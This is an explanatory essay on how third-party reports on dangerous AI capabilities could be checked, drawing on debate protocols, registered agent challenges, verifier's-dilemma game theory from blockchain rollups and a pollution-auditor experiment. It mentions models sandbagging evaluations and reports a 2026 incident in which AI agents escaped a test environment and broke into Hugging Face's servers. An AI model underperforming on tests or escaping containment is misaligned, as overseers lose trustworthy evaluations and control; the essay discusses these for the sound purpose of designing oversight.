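A report's conclusion rests on an argument, which also has parts. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI safety via debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge and repeatedly narrow their disagreement. If an evaluator concluded that a model can't break into a network, the challenger might object to the harness, then to one of its tools, then to that tool's version. The judge could check the version number without understanding the rest of the report.

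The proof that this works assumed that debaters had unlimited computing power, as the early work on refereed games did. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that when people debated physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

A small number shows how someone can know that a conclusion is false without knowing which step is wrong. Suppose Ben claims that 91 is prime, meaning that only 1 and 91 divide it exactly. If 91 were prime, it would have no divisor from 2 to 9, since a larger divisor would have to pair with a smaller one. Ben splits his claim in two:

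- No number from 2 to 5 divides 91.
- No number from 6 to 9 divides 91.

Ada tests whether 91 is prime without looking for divisors. If 91 were prime, multiplying 90 twos together and dividing the result by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. It leaves 64, so 91 is not prime and one of Ben's two statements must be false, but she can't tell which from this calculation. She can find the divisor 7 by trying every number, but for a number hundreds of digits long, finding a divisor may be impractical, while a test of this kind is still quick.

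When Ada and Ben disagreed about a computation, Ada could find his error because she had her own correct value for every step. Here she reached a correct conclusion by a different route, so she has nothing to compare with Ben's steps.

The same situation could arise in an evaluation. An evaluator argues that a model can't break into a network because it would fail on each of 100 possible routes. The challenger has strong evidence, from a source it can't disclose, that the model did get in, but doesn't know which route it used. If the challenger has to name one of the 100 claims as false, it will probably name a true one, and the referee will rule for the evaluator.

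A judge can't easily tell this from an honest evaluator facing a baseless objection, because in both cases one side offers a long argument and the other says it must contain a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano don't think the prime number example would defeat a real debate, because the honest side could explain why testing a number is easier than finding its divisors. They found no similar way to expose the dishonest side in the physics arguments.

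### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids hidden errors by requiring the first debater to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. The second debater reads it and names one faulty step, and the human judges only that step. An honest debater can win with a practical amount of computing power, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. When the trained system is in use, people trust the first debater's answer unless the second objects, as in optimistic verification.

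The method also allows for human disagreement. The first debater might claim that 75% of people would find a serious flaw in a study. If the second debater disputes this, the referee asks many people and compares their answers with the prediction.

Small errors in many such predictions must not add up to a wrong conclusion. Formally, if the probability behind each judgement changes by at most *δ*, the probability of the final answer must change by less than *Kδ*, where *K* is a constant. The number of human ratings needed grows with *K*². Even with *K* = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed judgement, although the constants in proofs of this kind are rarely chosen to keep such numbers small.

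The larger obstacle is the length of the argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI's own reasoning may be short while the version people can check is too long to produce. An argument that covered every way of breaking into a network would probably also be too long.

### Estimating where the error might be

The challenger doesn't have to find the false step in prover-estimator debate, a method introduced by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. It works as follows:

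1. The prover, who defends the conclusion, splits it into a few smaller claims.
2. The estimator, who acts as the challenger, states how likely each smaller claim is to be true.
3. The prover picks one claim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low.
4. The prover splits that claim in turn, and they repeat the process until a person can judge what remains.

If the prover correctly names the direction of the estimate's error, it earns more points the larger that error was. It also earns points if the estimator's new figures are inconsistent with its earlier ones.

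Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, so the estimate is wrong by 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the error among ten more claims in the next round, the estimate is wrong by about 1 point. The prover gains very little from hiding the error, and the estimator never has to find it.

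An honest prover can rely on winning only if it knows the correct answer to every smaller claim and its argument is stable. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of changing. A true conclusion loses if its argument is unstable. This bias is sensible for a regulator deciding whether to believe a model is safe, but it would be unfair to some careful evaluators.

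The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so it doesn't protect any particular report. The estimator's computing bound grows roughly eightfold with each extra claim in a split, which makes large splits impractical. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability.

### Why "cannot" is the hard case

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) replaced the average guarantee with one that applies to every question. The prover again splits its claim and states which parts are true. The challenger can win at once by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise it picks one part at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that part.

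If the conclusion is false, each round has at least a 1 in *ρ* chance of moving to a false part. After *d* rounds, the chance of catching the error is at least 1 in *ρ*^*d*. The table applies this to three arguments that have the same structure in each of three rounds:

| What the conclusion needs | What the prover claims | *ρ* | Debates needed to catch an error, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the parts to be true | Two-thirds are true | 4 | Up to 64 |
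| Most of 99 parts to be true | 50 are true | 50 | Up to 125,000 |
| All of 100 parts to be true | All are true | 100 | Up to 1 million |

"The model cannot do X" has the worst structure, because it is true only if every possible route to X fails. Similarly, "The safeguard holds" is true only if every attack fails. Li and colleagues also prove that better rules alone can't remove this burden. Any method that can only ask human judges questions, without knowing how they reach their answers, needs a number of questions that grows in proportion to *ρ*^*d*.

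An evaluator could make its argument more stable by relying on overlapping evidence. If 66 of 99 tests point to a missing capability, and a majority would be enough, a few bad tests won't change the conclusion. The referee would still have to judge whether an individual test was sound. It might be able to recognize a broken answer key, but it probably couldn't tell whether the model did its best on task 171. All these methods assume that people can correctly judge the last piece of the argument.

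*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies methods that need only one prover, even when the computation uses human judgement. These methods could remove the need for a challenger, but the report's conclusion would still have to be the result of a precisely defined computation.

### Agreeing on the challenge in advance

The parties can avoid an endless dispute by replacing "the model cannot do X" with a narrower claim. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for AI research agents. Its Discovery Certification Protocol checks whether other agents could have matched a result without the original agent's experiments.

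Before the original run, the researchers register the model, starting information, tools, budget, number of attempts and tolerance. Fresh agents then try to match the result without seeing the experimental data. If one gets within the tolerance by any permitted method, it refutes the claim. If all *n* attempts fail, the highest success rate consistent with those failures is

1 − *α*^(1/*n*),

where *α* is the accepted risk of error. With *α* at 1% and 96 attempts, the limit is 4.68%.

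In a task based on yacht data, the original agent scored 0.768, so with a tolerance of 0.05, challengers needed to reach 0.718. None of the 96 challengers did, and the best scored 0.464. On a packing puzzle, a single challenger session refuted the claim by finding two valid solutions. Ning and colleagues ran these audits themselves and issued no formal certificates.

For a hacking evaluation, the registered claim could be that a named model, with a named harness and 100 million tokens per attempt, succeeds less than 4.68% of the time. Applying registered claims to hacking evaluations is an inference. The parties would also need to choose the tolerance carefully. They might count 30 of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones" as a success, for example, because a human attacker could do the other two.

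A referee could settle such a claim, but it might not reassure anyone worried about attackers. If the true success rate were 4.68%, an attacker who made 50 attempts would succeed at least once 91% of the time. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 4,600 failures in a row. The number of attempts also affects what the challengers find. Ning and colleagues calculate that an audit with 96 attempts has only a 61.9% chance of discovering a method that works 1% of the time.

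The formula is also valid only if every attempt is a fair sample of what the registered challenger can do. It doesn't cover a better harness, a larger budget or a model that sandbags every time. Ning and colleagues included 45 control runs, but in the yacht audit these tested only whether an agent could copy a marker from a file and finish. An evaluation would need harder controls, such as a hidden task that the testers already know the model can solve.

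Registration replaces the question of whether elicitation was adequate with whether the evaluator followed the agreed plan, which a referee can check from the logs and transcripts. Someone still has to decide whether the plan is good enough. An evaluator that chose its own token budget could pick 2.5 million tokens and truthfully report weak results, so a regulator should set the minimum budget. The regulator would also have to raise it regularly, because falling token prices will let attackers afford longer runs.

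## Who would check the report, and why they might not

A regulator can set a minimum token budget, but someone has to go through the logs and object if the evaluator ignored it. That takes money and skilled people, and a challenger who finds no problems usually isn't paid. If challengers expect evaluators to be honest, they have little reason to check, and evaluators then have less reason to be honest. Blockchain researchers call this the verifier's dilemma.

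### A game between an evaluator and a challenger

Suppose an evaluator can post a false report. It gains *G* if nobody notices and loses its bond *B* if a challenger exposes the report. A challenger pays *c* to check the report and earns *R* if it is false. Take *c* as $50,000, *R* as $500,000, *G* as $2 million and *B* as $1 million, so that the reward is half the bond, as in the original Arbitrum design. The table leaves out the normal fee, which the evaluator earns either way.

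| | Report is false | Report is true |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger checks | Evaluator loses $1 million; challenger nets $450,000 | Evaluator gains nothing extra; challenger loses $50,000 |
| Challenger doesn't check | Evaluator gains $2 million; challenger gets nothing | Neither gains nor loses |

Neither the evaluator nor the challenger can stick to one choice. If the evaluator never cheats, the challenger saves money by not checking. But if the challenger never checks, the evaluator gains by cheating. If the evaluator then always cheats, the challenger gains by checking, and once the challenger always checks, the evaluator is better off not cheating.

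The only stable outcome is for both to be unpredictable, each at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing. If the evaluator cheats with probability *p*, checking brings the challenger *pR* − *c* on average, while not checking brings nothing. The two are equal when

*p* = *c* / *R* = 50,000 / 500,000 = 10%.

If the challenger checks with probability *q*, cheating brings the evaluator (1 − *q*)*G* − *qB* on average, and honesty brings nothing extra. These are equal when

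*q* = *G* / (*G* + *B*) = 2 / 3.

So one report in ten is false, the challenger checks two reports in three, and 3.3% of all reports are false and go unnoticed. The same rates could come from a market in which some evaluators cheat and others don't, without any evaluator choosing at random whether to cheat.

Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, solve this game with one sum serving as both bond and reward. Liu and Zeng (2025), in *Games in Public Announcement*, keep the two separate, and their result reduces to the formulas above when nobody earns a fixed fee. Some of the consequences are surprising:

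| Change to the example | False reports | Reports checked | False and unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 67% | 3.3% |
| Checking costs $25,000 | 5% | 67% | 1.7% |
| Reward rises to $1 million | 5% | 67% | 1.7% |
| Bond rises to $2 million | 10% | 50% | 5.0% |
| Bond and reward both double | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Gain from cheating rises to $20 million | 10% | 95% | 0.5% |

A larger bond alone makes things worse because it deters the evaluator, so the challenger can check less often before cheating becomes attractive again. A larger reward reduces cheating but doesn't lead to more checking. When more is at stake, the challenger checks more and fewer false reports get through, but each does more damage. If the damage equals the evaluator's gain, the average loss per report rises from about $67,000 to $95,000.

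The formulas also assume that checking costs less than the reward. Nine runs of the long hacking tasks priced earlier would cost over half a million dollars, so a challenger who needed that many runs would never check the report for a $500,000 reward.

### Objecting without looking

Landis (2023), in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups*, adds the option of challenging a result without checking it. Liu and Zeng work out when this pays. In the example, a challenger who would lose less than about $55,600 on a failed challenge does better to challenge without checking than to spend $50,000 on a check.

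Guessing rarely works in a dispute over a computation, because the challenger has to keep identifying which half of the computation is wrong and can't do that without having run the program. Guessing could work against an evaluation report if the referee responded to a complaint about grading by having experts re-mark the runs. The referee would then be doing the challenger's work, and the challenger could collect the reward for a lucky complaint.

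### Rare errors don't pay for checking

Suppose only 1% of reports are false. A check then earns the challenger $5,000 on average and costs $50,000. The reward would have to be $5 million for the challenger to break even, and $50 million if one report in a thousand were false. A forum post titled *Great post from Ed Felten on why verifiers are hard* describes the same problem with an analogy: "If cops are paid per crime solved, there will be no police." *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) states it as a theorem for machine-learning work: with any limited reward for catching cheats, checking stops being worthwhile once cheating is rare enough.

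No one knows how often evaluators misstate their results, but there is some evidence about developers. The research group Epoch AI compared the scores that eight developers reported for one model each with its own results on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The models were released between 2023 and 2025. The largest gap was 2.8 percentage points, for Llama 4 Maverick, and none of the gaps was statistically significant. Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare.

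The comparison could not have detected slight exaggeration, because a gap needed to be about 4 to 6 points to count as significant. Six of the seven developer-reported scores were higher than Epoch AI's. On average, the seven were 1.1 points higher, which could easily be chance. (The eighth score came from a third party, and the developer, Mistral, had endorsed it.) Seven accurate scores also can't rule out a fairly high rate of misstatement. If 35% of such scores were wrong, a sample of seven would still contain no wrong ones about 5% of the time.

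GPQA is also easy for outsiders to run, so a developer that inflated its score would risk quick exposure. An outside evaluator that misreported results on secret hacking tasks would face less of that risk. The comparison still suggests that a challenger who looks only for false headline numbers will rarely find any.

Honest mistakes make checking more worthwhile. If they alone made 12% of reports materially wrong, a check would bring in $60,000 on average, so the challenger would always check and nobody could profit from cheating. But a careful evaluator would then lose its $1 million bond on 12% of its reports, an average of $120,000 per report. Few nonprofits could afford that, so the rules would need a smaller penalty for honest mistakes, which would leave less money for rewards.

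Some people would check without any reward. Mamageishvili and Felten expect real systems to be safer than their formulas suggest, because some participants are altruistic or care about their reputation. A party that would suffer from a false report also has a reason to check. If it would lose *L*, the rate of false reports falls to *c* / (*R* + *L*). An insurer that stood to lose $4.5 million would bring the rate in the example down to 1%. Similarly, the forum post *Optimistic Rollup is not secure enough than you think* rejects most of the usual arguments that someone will check a blockchain anyway, but makes an exception for firms that pay out withdrawals early and lose their own money if the result proves false. It adds that even these firms may skip a check when an attack seems unlikely.

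### More challengers, less checking by each

Adding challengers might seem to solve the problem, but each one can hope that another will do the work. They also have to share the reward if several find the same error. Mamageishvili and Felten extend the game to any number of checkers. Applied to the example, their method gives these rates:

| Challengers | Each one checks | At least one checks | False reports | False and unnoticed |
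|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 42% | 67% | 12.7% | 4.2% |
| 5 | 20% | 67% | 14.8% | 4.9% |

Adding checkers doesn't change the chance that somebody checks, because that depends only on the evaluator's gain and bond. Cheating increases, because when checkers share the reward, it takes more false reports to make checking worthwhile. Mamageishvili and Felten therefore recommend as few checkers as possible, though they note that a system may need more than one in case some go offline. Liu and Zeng find that with two checkers, it can also be a stable outcome for one of them never to check.

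This weakens the case for approving many challengers to check evaluation reports. If five institutions were approved, each could reasonably assume that the other four were reading the transcripts. Giving each institution its own tasks to check would remove that excuse.

### The challenges that TAO takes for granted

The designers of TAO, the system that tolerates small numerical differences, give a set of payment conditions meant to keep everyone honest. Two kinds of check can expose a dishonest asserter. A random audit happens with probability *φ*, and users' fees pay for it. A voluntary challenge happens with probability *φ*_ch, and the challenger pays. If *ε*₁ is the share of frauds that a check misses, the chance of catching a fraud is

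*d* = (*φ* + *φ*_ch)(1 − *ε*₁).

An asserter can save money by running a cheaper model and passing off its output as the real one's. Let the honest computation cost *C*, the cheap one *C*′, and let *ε*₂ be the chance that an honest asserter is wrongly penalised. Honesty pays better if the penalty *S* satisfies

*S* > (*C* − *C*′) / (*d* − *ε*₂).

The penalty must also be large enough that the challenger's share covers the cost of the challenge and the audit committee's share covers its members' costs. Since all these conditions set minimums, Yao and colleagues can satisfy them together by requiring a large enough deposit.

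They assume the rate of voluntary challenges instead of deriving it. Their condition for a profitable challenge covers only the case where the asserter is guilty, but a challenger has to pay for the check before knowing whether that is true. With a $50,000 check and half the penalty going to the challenger, their condition requires a penalty of at least $100,000. If only 1% of results are false and the challenger has to check them all, the penalty would have to be at least $10 million.

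The assumption also affects the asserter. Suppose an honest evaluation costs $300,000, a sham one costs $50,000, and checks are always accurate. If random audits cover 5% of reports and volunteers challenge another 30%, a penalty of about $714,000 is enough to deter the sham. If the volunteers lose interest, the penalty must rise to $5 million. A cautious regulator would therefore set the penalty as if random audits were the only check.

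### Checks that don't depend on volunteers

A referee can avoid the dilemma by committing to check a fixed share of reports, whether or not it expects to find anything. Landis calculates that cheating is no longer worthwhile once that share exceeds *G* / (*G* + *B*), which is two-thirds in the example. The voluntary challenger checks at the same rate, but only because 10% of reports are false. An inspector with a fixed budget and orders to check slightly more than two-thirds of reports would deter cheating altogether, at a cost of about $33,000 per report.

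Commitment also makes large bonds useful. With a bond of $18 million, the inspector needs to check only 10% of reports. A voluntary challenger would also check 10%, but if the reward stayed at $500,000, one report in ten would still be false, and 9% of all reports would be false and unnoticed. However, few evaluators could post such a bond. Landis makes a similar point about blockchains, where an attacker could gain so much more than its bond that the inspector would have to check almost everything.

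Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Proof of Sampling*, design a system for AI outputs around random checks. After an asserter has submitted its result, the system sometimes picks another participant at random to repeat the computation, and neither knows in advance who the other will be. If a dishonest asserter can gain only its normal fee *F*, everyone's best choice is to be honest when the chance of a check exceeds

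*C* / ((1 − *r*)(*F* + *S*)),

where *r* is the share of participants under the asserter's control. For an evaluation that costs $300,000 and earns a fee of $400,000, with a $1 million penalty and one friendly checker in every four, the threshold is 29%. The result does not carry over to an evaluator with $2 million to gain from a false report, who would need more frequent checks. It also relies on computations that give identical results when repeated, which evaluations often don't.

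### Forced errors and attention tests

Blockchain designers have also tried to keep volunteers alert. TrueBit occasionally orders an asserter to give a wrong answer and pays a jackpot to whoever reports it. Teutsch and Reitwießner set these forced errors at about one task in a thousand, at times that checkers can't predict. To cover a checker's costs, the jackpot must be at least a thousand times the cost of one check. That is practical when a check costs a few cents, but if checking a report costs $50,000, the jackpot would have to be at least $50 million.

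According to a later design paper, *Bootstrapping a stable computation token* (2019), part of every task fee funds the jackpots. When several checkers report the same error, the total payout halves for each extra checker, so three would share a quarter of the jackpot and nobody gains by pretending to be many people. Koch and Reitwießner (2018), in *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit*, see unpredictability as the main drawback of the whole scheme and propose paying checkers who can prove that they ran the computation independently.

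An attention test can test whether checkers do the computation without needing a false result. In Mamageishvili and Felten's version, the asserter hides its result, so that a lazy checker can't copy it, and publishes a random number. Each checker hashes that number together with its own secret and the result it has computed. If the hash falls below a set limit, the checker must post a short message. A checker that hasn't done the computation can't tell whether it has to post, and it loses its stake if it guesses wrong.

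Lee (2025), in *Looking for Attention*, describes a simpler version called the Randomized Attention Test. The asserter publishes the root of the Merkle tree over the blockchain's state, as it normally would. Occasionally the system picks one checker at random and asks for the two fingerprints directly below the root. Only someone who has kept up with the computation should know them, and the system can verify the answer with a single hash. A checker that doesn't answer in time pays a penalty. If there are *N* checkers, a test takes place with probability *π*, and the penalty is *P*, staying alert pays when its cost per round is at most

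(*π* / *N*) · *P*.

Lee assumes that a checker spends $600 a month on its computer, or about 14 cents per ten-minute round. With ten checkers and a $498 penalty, testing 0.28% of rounds is enough, and each checker faces a test about every 25 days. With three challengers, a $50,000 checking cost and a $1 million penalty, the same formula gives a test rate of 15% of evaluation reports.

Passing the test doesn't prove that a checker could win a dispute. Lee cites the rollup Kroma, where a misconfigured virtual machine caused problems with a challenge in 2024. Similarly, someone challenging an evaluation report might have read every transcript but lack the staff or confidentiality terms needed to bring a case.

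A test for evaluation challengers would also need a question that only a diligent challenger could answer. A fingerprint of the evaluator's archive would be a poor test, because a challenger that has the archive can run a program to compute it in minutes without reading a transcript. A fingerprint of values computed inside the neural network would be a better test, but only for a challenger that has the weights and can repeat the arithmetic exactly. To test whether a challenger has examined the grading, the referee needs transcripts whose correct marks it already knows.

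### Planting errors in an evaluation report

Planted errors would supply those known answers. What follows is an inference, since the blockchain designs deal only with computations.

Planting a whole false report is expensive and dangerous. In the example, checking is worthwhile only if at least one report in ten is planted. With a $500,000 reward for each planted report, that averages $50,000 across all reports, as much as paying someone to check every one. A regulator or customer might also act on a planted report's false statement that a dangerous model is safe.

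Planting errors only in the challengers' copy, and not in the published report, would be safer. The referee could change ten of the 512 marks, or swap in transcripts from another version of the model, and deposit a sealed list of the changes beforehand. All challengers would need the same planted errors, because two challengers with different errors could find them by comparing copies. The developer should not see the original marks until the challenge window closes.

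The planted errors would also show how much weight to give a lack of objections. Suppose the report contains ten planted errors, and a challenger reports 12 wrong marks, eight of them planted and four real. The challenger found 80% of the planted errors, so there are probably about five real errors in total. If it had found none of the planted errors, its lack of objections would be no evidence that the rest of the report is correct.

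Planting errors to test challengers works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. Challengers would easily spot a changed mark on an obvious success, and the referee would struggle to imitate an exploit that every reviewer has missed. In the EnvOS experiments with corrupted records, the checkers' success depended heavily on who had designed the faults. Some errors are also expensive to plant. To test whether challengers notice weak elicitation, the referee would have to pay for extra runs with a deliberately poor harness.

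Landis also warns that if only a few known participants make deliberate mistakes, checkers will look only at their work. Every evaluator, including those with the best reputations, would therefore have to accept planted errors. As an alternative, Landis suggests hiding rewards that a checker can find only by searching properly, such as a code buried in a transcript. But a challenger could find the code with a text search and learn nothing about the grading.

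### Who gains from an objection

The games above assume a neutral challenger who wants the reward. Real challengers to an AI evaluation would have other interests, and they would be few because secrecy keeps most people from seeing the evidence.

The developer is usually the best equipped to check the report, but it has an incentive to correct only the errors that hurt it. It will spend $50,000 to correct a false finding that its model is dangerous, but a $500,000 reward won't persuade it to expose a flattering error that is worth millions to it.

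If only developers challenge reports, the reports could therefore become more accurate but also more biased. Suppose that 10 reports in 100 are wrongly alarming and another 10 are wrongly reassuring. If developers get all the alarming reports corrected but none of the reassuring ones, the number of wrong reports falls from 20 to 10, but all the remaining errors make models look safer than they are. A regulator who saw many successful challenges could easily miss this bias.

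An evaluator that the developer chooses and pays may, like the developer, not want to expose a flattering mistake. If so, the evaluator's bond would offer little protection, since the developer could quietly cover the loss. Refusing payment helps, but an unpaid evaluator still needs the developer's permission to test the next model.

Rival developers would have the skill and a strong motive to expose a flattering report, but no developer would willingly show a rival its model or transcripts. Customers and insurers would suffer from a wrongly reassuring report, but they generally lack the access and expertise to check it. This leaves government institutes. Their staff earn a salary whatever they find, so they don't need a reward for checking, but they do need a budget and an instruction to check even reports that look fine.

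### Insiders

A developer's own staff can check a report more easily than anyone outside. They may know that the evaluator received the wrong version of the model, or that the company withheld an awkward test result. But an employee who speaks up risks losing their job, and neither a bond nor a reward in the dispute procedure makes up for that risk.

A recent case at OpenAI shows how hard such situations can be to judge from outside. In October 2026 the company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied firing them over safety concerns or speaking out, and gave no further detail.

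The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which the company's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was part of his job. The researchers' letter said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. All three fear that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals has discouraged open disagreement about safety.

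The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. Either way, an employee elsewhere could reasonably conclude that giving an evaluator information is personally risky. If insiders are to support challenges, they need written rules, agreed before the evaluation starts, about what they may tell the evaluator and the referee. Such rules would protect a careful employee and make a real breach easier to prove.

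### What changed pollution auditors' reports in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to make outside inspectors honest comes from factories. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The law required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the regulator. The plants chose their own auditors and paid them about $480 per audit on average. A proper audit cost around $800 to carry out, so many auditors probably skipped some measurements.

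The experiment covered 473 plants, and chance decided which ones stayed under the old rules. For the other half, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of about $900.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

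Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors. About 56% of those repeated readings met the legal limit, but the auditors had reported 85% as meeting it, so roughly 29% of all readings were falsely compliant. The auditors often chose a figure just inside the limit, as the results for airborne particles show:

| Rules | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Repeated readings just below the limit |
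|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

("Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.)

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from having better auditors. The plants responded by polluting less, and the dirtiest made the largest cuts. Some false reporting remained, as the 39% in the table shows.

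Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't isolate each one's effect. They argue that the parts support one another. Without random assignment, an auditor still benefits from a reputation for leniency, even if someone sometimes repeats its readings. And a plant can pay its auditor on the side if nobody repeats the readings. They do have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own.

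Nobody appears to have tried this with AI evaluators, and some parts would be hard to copy. Random assignment needs several evaluators with the same skills, because a specialist in hacking can't replace one in biology. A central fund would remove the developer's control over fees but not over access, so the regulator would also have to require developers to give access to whichever evaluator it assigned.

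Repeated readings should transfer better to AI evaluations. Pollution changes from day to day, so a different reading ten days later didn't prove that an auditor had lied, but the pattern across hundreds of readings revealed widespread false reporting. An agent's scores also vary from run to run. By the simple formula for random variation, if a second evaluator repeated 20% of the 512 tasks, or 102 of them, the two scores on those tasks could differ by almost 14 percentage points even if both evaluators were honest. Averaged over 20 reports, the difference due to chance would be at most about 3 points. One re-run would rarely expose an evaluator that slightly understated dangerous abilities in every report, but a few years of re-runs could.

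## Deadlines, delay and disputes brought to obstruct

Accepting a report by default requires a waiting period, because silence before the deadline may only mean that someone is still checking. But by the time a challenger checks an AI evaluation, the developer may have already released, changed or replaced the model. The engineers who repeated pollution readings in Gujarat could return to the same factory two weeks later.

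### Why rollups wait a week

A rollup's window is long mainly because an attacker might block a challenger's messages, but it must also leave time to repeat the computation and respond. Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues (2024), in *BoLD*, put the minimum challenge period at

*C* + *D*,

where *D* is the time an honest party needs for all its moves when nothing interferes, and *C* is the total time for which an attacker can keep its messages off Ethereum. They estimate *D* at several hours and, conservatively, *C* at about a week. Arbitrum credits the week to Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, who proposed it as the longest an attacker could hold up the network before people stepped in.

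In Arbitrum's older design, each side of a dispute has a chess clock with one challenge period on it. A side's clock runs only while it has to move, and a side that runs out of time loses. A dishonest side can let its whole clock run down, and blocked messages can use up most of the honest side's time, so one dispute can last two challenge periods.

Blocking messages costs money, because the attacker has to bribe whoever assembles Ethereum's blocks to leave them out. Arbitrum's *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* models this as a bidding war. The window contains *T* blocks, and the defender must get a message into *N* of them. The attacker can guarantee victory if its budget is at least

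(*T* − *N* + 1) / *N*

times the defender's. The defender can offer one *N*th of its budget for each message, and the attacker has to beat that offer in *T* − *N* + 1 blocks to leave too few for the defender. A week has about 50,000 blocks, and an honest party needs at most about 60 messages, so the ratio is about 832. Against an attacker with $10 billion, roughly what a thief could take from Arbitrum, the defender needs about $12 million. The figure drops to $5.6 million if about 2% of blocks come from operators who follow the standard software's rules, which make blocking much more expensive.

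By the same formula, a one-day window would raise the $12 million to about $84 million, so a long window helps a poor challenger hold out against a rich opponent.

### Losing slowly on purpose

Some attackers can profit from delay without getting a false result accepted. The version of Arbitrum launched in 2020 made such delay possible because it let each party fight only one dispute at a time. Suppose an attacker controls ten parties. One posts a false result, and the other nine back the true one. The attacker has the first party face the other nine before it faces anyone honest, and each of the nine uses all its allotted time before deliberately losing.

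If *N* parties each post a bond to obstruct, they delay the result by about 2*N* challenge periods. With one-week periods, ten bonds cause a delay of about 20 weeks. The true result is still eventually accepted, but nobody can withdraw money in the meantime.

Running every dispute at once would remove the queue but multiply the work. Honest parties can't tell who else is honest, so each has to post its own bond and dispute every attacker's claim. Ten honest parties facing ten attackers would create 100 disputes. Arbitrum instead limited participation to a list of well-known organisations until it introduced the BoLD (Bounded Liquidity Delay) protocol in February 2025.

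### How BoLD limits the delay

BoLD makes the dispute a contest between results, regardless of who backs them. It works as follows:

1. Each party commits to its whole execution trace as well as its result. Every later move must match that commitment, so an attacker who backs the true result can't defend it badly on purpose. If an honest party goes offline, any honest stranger can continue from its last move.
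2. All the rival claims enter the dispute together. Where two conflict, the parties split them into smaller claims about fewer steps.
3. Every claim has a timer that runs only while no rival contradicts it. The protocol credits that time towards the original claims.
4. A claim wins once it has a full challenge period of credit. If the attacker goes silent, the true claim gains time. If the attacker keeps objecting, the dispute reaches a single step, which Ethereum checks.

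On Arbitrum One, the challenge period is about 6.4 days, and a dispute adds at most one more period. A result is therefore final in under two weeks, no matter how many false claims an attacker posts. Arbitrum rounds these figures to seven and 14 days.

Cartesi's protocol runs a knockout tournament that eliminates half the claims in each round. Alvarez and colleagues calculate that eight false claims could keep it going for five weeks, while BoLD would finish in two. A version of the tournament that searches at two levels of detail could take 16 weeks even if nobody blocked any messages. Most of these researchers work for the company behind Arbitrum, but the difference follows from the protocols' rules, since a knockout needs more rounds as claims are added and BoLD has no rounds.

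BoLD's weakness is that an attacker can force honest parties to do a lot of work. Committing to every state of a long computation would take too much computation, so BoLD, like Verde, searches at increasingly fine levels of detail. Arbitrum uses three levels, and an attacker who posts many false claims at one level can force honest parties to answer each of them at the next.

### What a false claim should cost

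Arbitrum sets its main bond by the harm a delay would cause. In October 2024 its users had about $3.4 billion they might want to withdraw. If they could earn 5% a year elsewhere, an extra week's wait would cost them about $3.27 million. Arbitrum requires 3,600 ETH (Ethereum's currency) from anyone who posts a result, about $9.2 million at the price it used. Challengers also post 555 ETH and 79 ETH at the finer levels of a dispute. Under Arbitrum's assumptions, attackers have to spend $6.46 for every dollar honest parties need for their defence.

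*Fraud Proofs Are Broken*, by a developer of Cartesi's protocol, argues that this advantage is too small, because the attacker could win billions while the defender only gets its own money back. If an attacker burns $1 billion, a defender with a tenfold advantage still needs $100 million. In what the article calls a "proof of whale" attack, the richer side wins by creating false identities, each with its own claim, until the honest side runs out of computers, or of money for transaction fees or bonds.

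Raising the advantage requires much larger bonds. Suppose $1,000 covers the computing and fees for one dispute. A tenfold advantage would require bonds of $10,000, $100,000 and $1 million at BoLD's three levels. A hundredfold advantage would require $100,000, $10 million and $1 billion. *Fraud Proofs Are Broken* finds a similar weakness in Optimism's design, where the defender has no comparable advantage. It also acknowledges that Cartesi's own design has to give up speed, safety or low bonds.

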